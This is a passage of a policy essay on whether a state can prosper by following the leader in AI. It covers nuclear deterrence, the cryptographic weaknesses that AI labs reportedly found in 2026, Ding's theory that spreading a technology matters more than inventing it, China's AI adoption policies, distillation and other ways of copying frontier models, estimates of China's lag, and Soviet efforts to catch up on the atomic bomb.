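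Nuclear weapons are also much better at deterring an invasion of the homeland than at protecting export markets, foreign influence or marginal territory. In Fearon's example, China gets AGI first and uses better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If the United States led instead, the same technology might permanently prevent China from taking Taiwan, without American troops entering China. A follower with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally can't rely on nuclear deterrence.

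### Coalitions

States have often joined forces against one that threatened to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this idea only briefly. They say that if AI does not bring a decisive advantage, the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least if they act together, and those nations may eventually catch up. But this assumes there is no decisive advantage, which is much of what a worried follower wants to know. Countries that pooled chips, talent and money could shorten their lag, but they would need time to negotiate, and the leader could offer some of them access to its AI if they stayed out. American allies might well prefer that offer to a partnership with China.

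### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A lead in AI can help its holder find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update cannot patch them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

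Nobody outside a small circle knows how serious the weaknesses are. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and that this stayed secret from the summer until December. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Officials in both countries said the public faced no immediate threat.

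At first sight, this matches what people who fear a decisive lead have predicted. Two private companies found something that could expose other countries' secrets, and a rival that judged American AI by the products on sale would have known nothing about it for months.

Some of the harm could also be permanent, because a state that changes its codes still cannot protect old messages that a rival has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the US government. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The United States could presumably do the same to them.

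Still, such a discovery would fall far short of domination. Exploiting it might take a lot of computing power. It would help with spying, and perhaps with cyberattacks, but it would not stop a nuclear missile. Fearon suggested in 2025 that states could protect nuclear orders by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, held by sender and receiver. Because the codes would be random and locked away on paper, a mathematical breakthrough would not reveal them.

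The same flaws also endangered the United States, which had found them. American banks, companies and agencies use the same public codes as everyone else, so the government had a strong reason to warn them. The NSA urged the operators of sensitive national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). But China could also learn from the public warning that the weaknesses existed and that the new standards did not share them.

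A follower can act on that warning without frontier AI, because the new standards are public. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Protecting the rest may take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A leader that migrated quickly could exploit slower states for some time.

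Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports caution about publishing dangerous results, but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her company sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

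Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view. This suggests that laboratories can get such results once their models are good enough, so a Chinese laboratory nine months behind might find the weaknesses about nine months later, or sooner now that it knows there are some to find. But both companies had frontier models, so their success is little evidence of what a weaker model can do.

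Chinese models can help with related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which researchers at universities in Finland and China credited such models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to withstand future computers. The researchers rated 25 of the weaknesses critical. There is no evidence that these include the flaws the American companies are withholding.

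American officials do not seem to have assumed the secret was safe. VandeHei reports that some feared China could steal the work, and that the administration asked the labs to pause it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes the accounts of a pause. Defending against the flaws also meant telling more people about them, including the British. This weakens the hope that other countries will unite against the leader, since the United States used its knowledge to help an ally.

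Months of exclusive knowledge can therefore give a state real power, though limited in this case. The world was also lucky that cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers and had a replacement ready. A fast takeoff might produce many such discoveries at once, in fields where no replacement exists. A follower could not count on a public warning each time.

### Which arguments support following

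Following makes sense only if the follower can catch up before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Because factories and armies take a long time to build, the follower could have enough time, provided it gets AGI well before the leader finishes rearming. A state like China is best placed to do this because it already has a large industry and can copy quickly. Leaks from the leader would also help the follower get AGI sooner. If the leader tightened its security or cut off the follower's chips, the leader would finish rearming before the follower could catch up, even with slow factories.

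The claim that a small lead brings little leverage is also strong enough to support a fast-follower strategy, but only while the lead stays small. In a fast takeoff, when the follower would most need the claim to hold, the lead is least likely to stay small.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is mostly a reason to expect incomplete dominance. A nuclear-armed follower would probably keep its independence, but it could lose Taiwan, its export markets and many of its secrets. If nuclear weapons cut the follower's potential loss to a tenth, the threshold in the earlier worked example rises tenfold, which favours following. But the probability to compare with that threshold also rises, because it now includes these lesser defeats, which are more likely than conquest.

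Coalitions are too uncertain to plan around. A follower without nuclear weapons or much industry would have to rely on an ally for protection, and the obvious ally may be the state leading in AGI.

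## Why spreading AI through an economy may matter more than inventing it

A state that comes second in AI can keep its independence and still end up much poorer than the leader. That risk depends partly on whether growth comes mainly from having the best AI first or from using good AI widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that wide use matters more.

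### Ding's theory

A general-purpose technology can change almost every industry, as the steam engine and electricity did. Ding argues that such technologies shift economic power between countries through diffusion, their spread into everyday use. An invention brings large gains only when ordinary firms reorganise their work around it. In the past this took decades, and by then firms in many countries could use the invention. The country whose firms used it most widely and best gained the most, even if the invention came from elsewhere.

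Ding gave the US Senate's intelligence committee some evidence that spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). He cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that later productivity was more closely related to how widely information about new products and processes circulated than to research spending or patents. Both findings are encouraging for a follower, but neither shows that foreign knowledge is easy to absorb. Ding warns that much of it is tacit, meaning people learn it by working where the technology developed.

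He also limits the theory to economic growth and accepts that being first may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains. The theory therefore supports only the premise that most of AI's economic value comes from using it. It doesn't address the fear that the leading state could use AI to disable a rival's forces.

### How America out-adopted Japan

In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, Ding said the closest parallel to AI was the competition between the United States and Japan in computing. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan's whole economy to overtake theirs. But American firms outside the computer industry adopted computers and the internet more effectively than Japanese firms did, and the United States pulled ahead.

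Ding's explanation is what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that let a technology spread. Its first part is a broad supply of competent engineers. Having many people who can make a computer system work in an insurance office matters more than having a few brilliant ones. The United States could recruit software engineers from all over the world, while Japan relied much more on its own.

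The skills also have to spread from one place to another, and common standards help. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, published a model curriculum for universities. Firms had a better idea of what graduates knew when their courses followed a curriculum like this. Standards for storing data help software spread too, because a program written for one firm can then work in another.

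Finally, firms need links to the laboratories that develop new methods. American researchers can found companies without handing most of the intellectual property to their universities, so they take their knowledge with them into business. In Germany, the Fraunhofer institutes make this link by turning research into methods that ordinary companies can use.

The dot-com crash ruined many investors, but computing still raised productivity. Ding thinks that today's giant AI data centres could similarly lose money for the companies that build them and still benefit the economy.

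The case shows that leading in one important industry is not enough. It is weaker evidence that a country can safely follow, because the United States also invented much of modern computing. An earlier transition in Ding's book is a better example of following. Britain led in steam power, and the United States and Germany later overtook it, though they had decades to do so.

### The marathon and the American runner

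RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this reasoning to American policy. It argues that national security circles are wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI that someone will win within a few years. It argues that the race will instead be a "diffusion marathon", and most of the paper is a national strategy for running it.

Such a strategy could include the measures Ding recommended to the Senate: more support for community colleges, and applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. The United States already has many organisations that could do this, including agricultural extension services, small business centres and libraries. But the US National Science Foundation's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* found that they lack the staff, training and money to add AI to their work. Ding also worries that restrictions on foreign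 students and cuts to higher education are weakening the advantage that helped the United States beat Japan.

This advice is awkward for a follower because, under the theory, the same country could both have the best models and use them most widely. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to do so.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding distinguishes two kinds of rising power. States with a diffusion deficit invent new technologies well but adopt them poorly, and outsiders overestimate them. He puts China in this group, along with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. A fast follower needs a diffusion surplus, a term that ChinaTalk quotes from Ding's research for states that invent less but adopt well.

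To measure the difference, he sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. The innovation measures included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion measures included the links between universities and businesses.

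| Measure in Ding's testimony | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank on access to and use of digital technology, 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

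These figures are old, and some are poor measures of what the theory describes. Conference papers are an odd way to judge whether a university trains the competent, unexceptional engineers Ding considers most important. Averaging ranks also hides large successes. Ding acknowledges that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but regards them as exceptions.

His record on Chinese AI is mixed too. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Recent estimates put the lag at nine months or less. But if Chinese laboratories are better than he thought and Chinese firms are still slow to adopt AI, the diffusion deficit has grown.

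In the UBS interview, Ding still held that China is well behind in cloud computing and in digitizing business records. An AI system can do little for a company whose records are on paper. He added that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for subscriptions to language models. But low spending on subscriptions is only limited evidence of low use, because a company may rely heavily on a free downloadable model.

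### What Beijing is doing about it

China's government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it wants China to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

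Many of the measures resemble those on Ding's list. They include AI teaching at every level of education, training for workers, technical standards, closer ties between universities and industry, and national bases for testing applications. The State Council also wants more tolerance for trials that fail. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that China has since made AI education compulsory in primary and secondary schools. Today's pupils, however, will take years to reach the workforce.

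In January 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. By 2027, they want three to five general-purpose AI models in serious use in manufacturing, 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications that other firms can copy. They also plan to choose 1,000 companies as examples for others to follow.

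For small firms, they encourage local governments to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of trying AI. They also want more consultants who "understand AI and know industry", and they plan to send teams of experts into industrial parks. Ding thinks China is weakest at this work of bringing knowledge from the frontier to small factories.

The legislature then passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology and giving priority to broad, practical use. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that the plan promotes cloud computing among companies. She links this to the chip shortage, since firms that share computers in the cloud leave fewer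 chips idle. Wider use of the cloud would also help with one of the weaknesses Ding identified.

Observers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" and reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models.

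Unlike the AI+ Initiative, the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the draft promised to "explore development paths" of AGI. This is consistent with a fast-follower strategy as well as with a race to build AGI first, as is Chinese executives' talk of AGI.

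### The investor-state

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard call China's approach "diffusion-forward". In an April 2026 working paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they argue that China treats AI as an input to production, most valuable in industries where the country already has scale. The state promotes AI partly as a shareholder, through more than 2,000 government investment funds. Beijing sets a goal, local governments turn it into local targets, and state money goes to companies that can help meet them.

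Their main example is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into local car supply chains. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

That manufacturing speed doesn't show that the robots do useful work. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says UBTECH's technology still needs much improvement. Robot hands are clumsy, and models trained on text are poor at judging distances or predicting how objects will move. Chen expects solving these problems could take five to ten years. If China succeeds, it may repeat what happened with solar panels and electric cars, where fierce competition brought low prices but also overcapacity and trade disputes.

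The Chinese cities that lead in AI depend on migrant workers who are not officially registered as residents. Chen argues that local officials have little formal responsibility for these workers, so they feel little pressure to slow down when AI takes migrants' jobs. This political arrangement may speed up adoption, but the risk is that the job losses are ignored until they cause unrest.

### What the adoption figures measure

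The 70 percent target is hard to interpret because the State Council did not specify whether it refers to people, households, companies or devices sold. The target also combines agents with "smart terminals", which include phones, cars and watches. China could make much of the progress towards it as people replace their phones, without any factory changing how it works. Even the new phones may do less than their makers hope. Brookings reports that Chinese phones designed to operate apps for their owners have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps.

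Local figures have similar problems. The Shanghai government's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026) reports that the city's efforts have "connected" more than 360,000 enterprises and "empowered" over 7,000 core companies, cutting operating costs by 20 percent. The city government has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the paper defines neither "connected" nor "empowered". Only about one company was "empowered" for every fifty "connected".

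Chen and Rithmire cite 1,177 generative AI services registered with China's internet regulator by early 2026, about a quarter of them from organisations linked to the state. That figure counts the services available, some of which may have hardly any users. Developers abroad have adopted Chinese models widely, but that raises productivity in other countries.

Adoption inside factories is less impressive. PolicyCN's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* reports that state-owned companies and industrial champions, such as the battery maker CATL, dominate adoption. They mostly use AI for single tasks, such as inspecting products with cameras, and rarely to reorganise a whole process. Chen and Rithmire find that deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Early adoption of a general-purpose technology often looks like this, so the pattern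 doesn't prove Ding right about China or show that the new policies have worked.

Ding would ignore surveys in which 90 percent of businesses say they use AI, because companies interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers to look at job advertisements for AI engineers and at the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) each industry uses. Token counts include waste and entertainment, but they at least measure use.

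### When AI can do the work of adoption

In the past, general-purpose technologies spread slowly partly because skilled people were scarce. Ding's example of someone with the basic skills that AI requires is a developer who can adjust an open-source model with data from one industry and show how it could fit into a company's work. But this is mostly software work, which AI agents are already good at. If an agent could organise a company's records, connect the model to its systems and teach the staff, a small factory might not need a developer.

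Faster adoption would make the follower's lag more important. Suppose the follower gets each technology nine months after the leader. That delay is 2.5 percent of a 30-year adoption period but more than a third of a two-year one. Over 30 years, good schools or cheap electricity could easily make up for it. With faster adoption, the leader's companies would start first, with better models, and the inventor could keep its best model for its own use. Even for older technologies, Ding accepts that the pioneer has a head start in adoption.

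AI research is the most worrying case for a follower. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, without building a factory or persuading a customer, and that could directly help it build more capable models. So the historical delay between invention and widespread use protects followers least in the activity that could produce a fast takeoff.

Chen thinks that even AGI would not spread through the physical economy by itself. Tesla had perhaps the world's most advanced self-driving system, but it needed years of work in factories and with suppliers to mass-produce competitive cars. The example is only partly convincing because Tesla relied on human engineers, and AGI could do much of their work. But someone would still have to build the factories, as in Fearon's example of the drone swarm, and regulators could require long tests.

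Adoption would therefore probably speed up unevenly. In software, finance and research, the inventor could also be the first to deploy AI widely. In manufacturing, China might have the advantage because it has more factories, suppliers and electricity. Cheap AI engineers would even help China with its diffusion deficit, since a shortage of human engineers would matter less. But China lacks the chips it would need to run them.

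Ding's two preferred measures, demand for AI engineers and the number of tokens companies use, could give a follower some warning. If people are still doing the work of adoption, the two should rise together. If token use soars in ordinary industries while companies advertise fewer AI engineering jobs, AI may be taking over that work, and the follower would then have less time than followers had with earlier technologies.

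## How followers copy frontier models, and how far behind they are

A follower needs good models before it can spread AI through its economy, and the strategy depends on getting them cheaply by copying. Sometimes a laboratory can reproduce a rival's result after learning only that the experiment worked. It can also read the rival's papers, hire its staff, train on its model's answers or steal the model itself.

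### News, papers and people

Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending money on ideas that fail. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed after one had shown it could be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

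Published research helps the leader as well as the follower. DeepSeek has invented several ways to save compute and publishes its work, so American laboratories can use them too.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but others move to the companies with the most chips. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes may well help the leader more than its followers.

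Theft could give a follower more at once than any other way of copying, though a follower that steals research notes instead of the model itself still has to train its own model. A successful thief would keep quiet, so outsiders can't tell how much theft has contributed to any follower's progress.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The follower writes a large number of questions and has the teacher answer them, preferably with its working shown. It throws out the wrong or badly written answers, then trains the student to produce answers like the rest. In the original technical sense of distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide much less of this information, so a rival has to learn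 mainly from the text.

The student model learns skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate, such as how to break a proof into steps or fix a certain kind of bug. It doesn't get the teacher's parameters, or knowledge that the answers never included. The follower also doesn't learn how the leader trained the teacher, which it would need to know to build the teacher's successor.

A small student model can also hold less of what the teacher knows. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

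| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text. R1 has many more parameters in total than it has active ones, so even the largest student is much smaller than its teacher.

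The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the other two tests. The smallest student still solves most of MATH, but on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it scores only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability distillation preserves in a very small model.

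### Copying with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up by using it more efficiently: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because if both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

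A follower might invent better methods because it has to be clever with scarce resources. It can also take more risks, since failed experiments cost much more for a leader whose training runs are many times larger. But laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so the leader, which has more compute, can test more ideas. Some inventions also work better at larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Epoch AI thinks invention probably favours the leader. That makes it harder for a follower to overtake, because the other two methods mainly help it catch up.

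Copying the leader's methods takes time. Even if a follower completely understood a new model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not let them skip the research.

Using the leader's models is more promising for the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Distilling R1 into Qwen cut the compute the student needed for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, by several orders of magnitude when judged by MATH, but only by a factor of several when judged by GPQA. Epoch AI therefore looks for cases that cover a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of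 its size with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time.

These cases measure savings in text and in parameters, neither of which converts easily into compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but does not eliminate it. If the saving were fourfold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40 percent.

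The fourfold saving would be larger than what Mansfield's imitators achieved, but it would apply only to compute. Distilled models also often do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind. And the follower depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its best models.

### Learning from a model's own attempts

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in 2026 that people exaggerate how much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation. In his account, the big improvements now come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. The model learns from its own attempts, and copying another model's answers can even hinder it.

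Copied answers are useful at the start, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. But a laboratory can get past this stage without them by having its model try each problem many times and training it on the best attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any example solutions, and it worked, though the process was less efficient and the results were slightly odd. The harder part is building a large variety of problems and automatic graders that the model can't trick, and a laboratory has to do that for itself.

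Millidge adds that American laboratories buy example solutions too, from human experts hired through companies such as Scale and Mercor. Chinese laboratories use American models because the models are cheaper and less trouble than experts. If they lost access to the models, they could hire Chinese mathematicians and doctors instead.

Epoch AI agrees that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so the two mostly differ on how much a follower would slow down without a model to distill. Recent events suggest that it would slow down noticeably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, missed the November date for its next flagship model, which a person familiar with the matter blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly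 turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, started distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. This switch suggests that Moonshot finds copied answers valuable.

These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and a late model is far short of the collapse that Millidge argued against. But a delay of a few months matters to a follower that is only a few months behind.

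### The Reuters review

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation in China has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialised workers to prepare the training material (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

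In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should share programming work, then trained a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

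Official documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. The January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, for instance, includes guidance supporting distillation. A small distilled model that inspects car parts is useful to a country that wants AI in its factories, even if it does not reduce the country's lag at the frontier.

Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some collection of these answers could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments.

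One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The documents aren't enough to resolve this disagreement. GPT-4o was already an old model when the Meituan paper used it, so the paper is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories get close to the frontier. The American companies' accusations are more relevant. According to Constantin, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much Moonshot's models improved.

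*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, suggests a way to test whether Chinese models depend heavily on distillation. American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests about hacking and weapons, so a rival can't easily copy those skills. If Chinese models depended heavily on distillation, they should be weaker in these fields than elsewhere. There is some sign of this. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the coding tests that Zhipu reported, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 in simulated cyberattacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, significantly below the newest frontier models.

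Other explanations fit too. Chinese laboratories may focus more on coding because customers pay for it, and companies tend to report the tests on which their models score well. Distillation has probably helped Chinese laboratories a good deal, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

### Measuring the lag

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 vary almost as widely. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* says that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared in a report on Kimi K3 that China had caught up.

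Government testers are less impressed, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and UK AISI, which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. Two other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These estimates are a fair guide to China because most of the best open models are Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the other estimate, from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

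| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | about 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
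| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Tom's Hardware, reporting Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task completed | 4.4 |

Kimi K3 appears twice, with one lag more than three times the other. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese laboratories do well. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is, and then the general ability that best explains an AI model's results on all of them. Scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's comes closer to measuring general capability.

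Laboratories can also train models to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected this kind of tuning in Kimi K3, which he found brittle despite its excellent scores (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). Clark has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the results on secret tests are consistent with it.

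### Percentages, forecasts and hidden models

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the most flattering figure for China. It reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September, down from 9 percent in May. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that China was two to three months behind.

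A follower can trail by a small percentage on a test and still be months behind, because test scores have a ceiling. Suppose the leader scores 95 out of 100 and the follower 92. The gap is about 3 percent, but if the leader needed six months to get from 92 to 95, the follower is six months behind. It also makes 60 percent more mistakes. The gap can also change suddenly whenever either side releases a model. A run of American releases helped widen the gap on the Artificial Analysis index to 18 points by December.

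The nine-month estimate of China's lag is mostly a forecast. Ahmed reported in November that Chinese models might fall that far behind as the United States restricted chips and distillation. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes the US lead growing from between three and six months to nine, but nobody had yet measured such an increase.

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Most of those above measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, but one can also estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the first measure, but projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would take nearly nine months from the April launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to match it. The second figure is larger because American models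 have been improving faster on Epoch AI's index.

All these estimates also depend on the date from which the lag is measured. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, six weeks before its limited launch. Fable 5, a model of similar ability for ordinary customers, came out only in June. Measuring from Fable 5's release instead of Anthropic's internal use therefore makes the lag about three and a half months shorter. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models as well, but scaling01 thinks American ones test theirs for longer before release, which might add another month to the lag. Keeping a model private also delays copying, because a follower can't distil a model it can't query.

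## States that caught up in earlier technologies, and states that did not

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years but never matched IBM's computers, although it copied American designs in both cases. Chinese AI laboratories are months behind American ones, a short lag by comparison. But Samsung started about four years behind in memory chips and overtook the leaders, while other followers copied for decades and stayed behind.

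### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two.

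The stolen American papers didn't save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to make the plutonium, and it began with very little uranium. It seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, opened mines at home and in Eastern Europe, and built reactors and a chemical plant. Holloway regards the uranium supply as the main limit on the project's speed. Soviet physicists also repeated many American measurements, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the papers were a trap.

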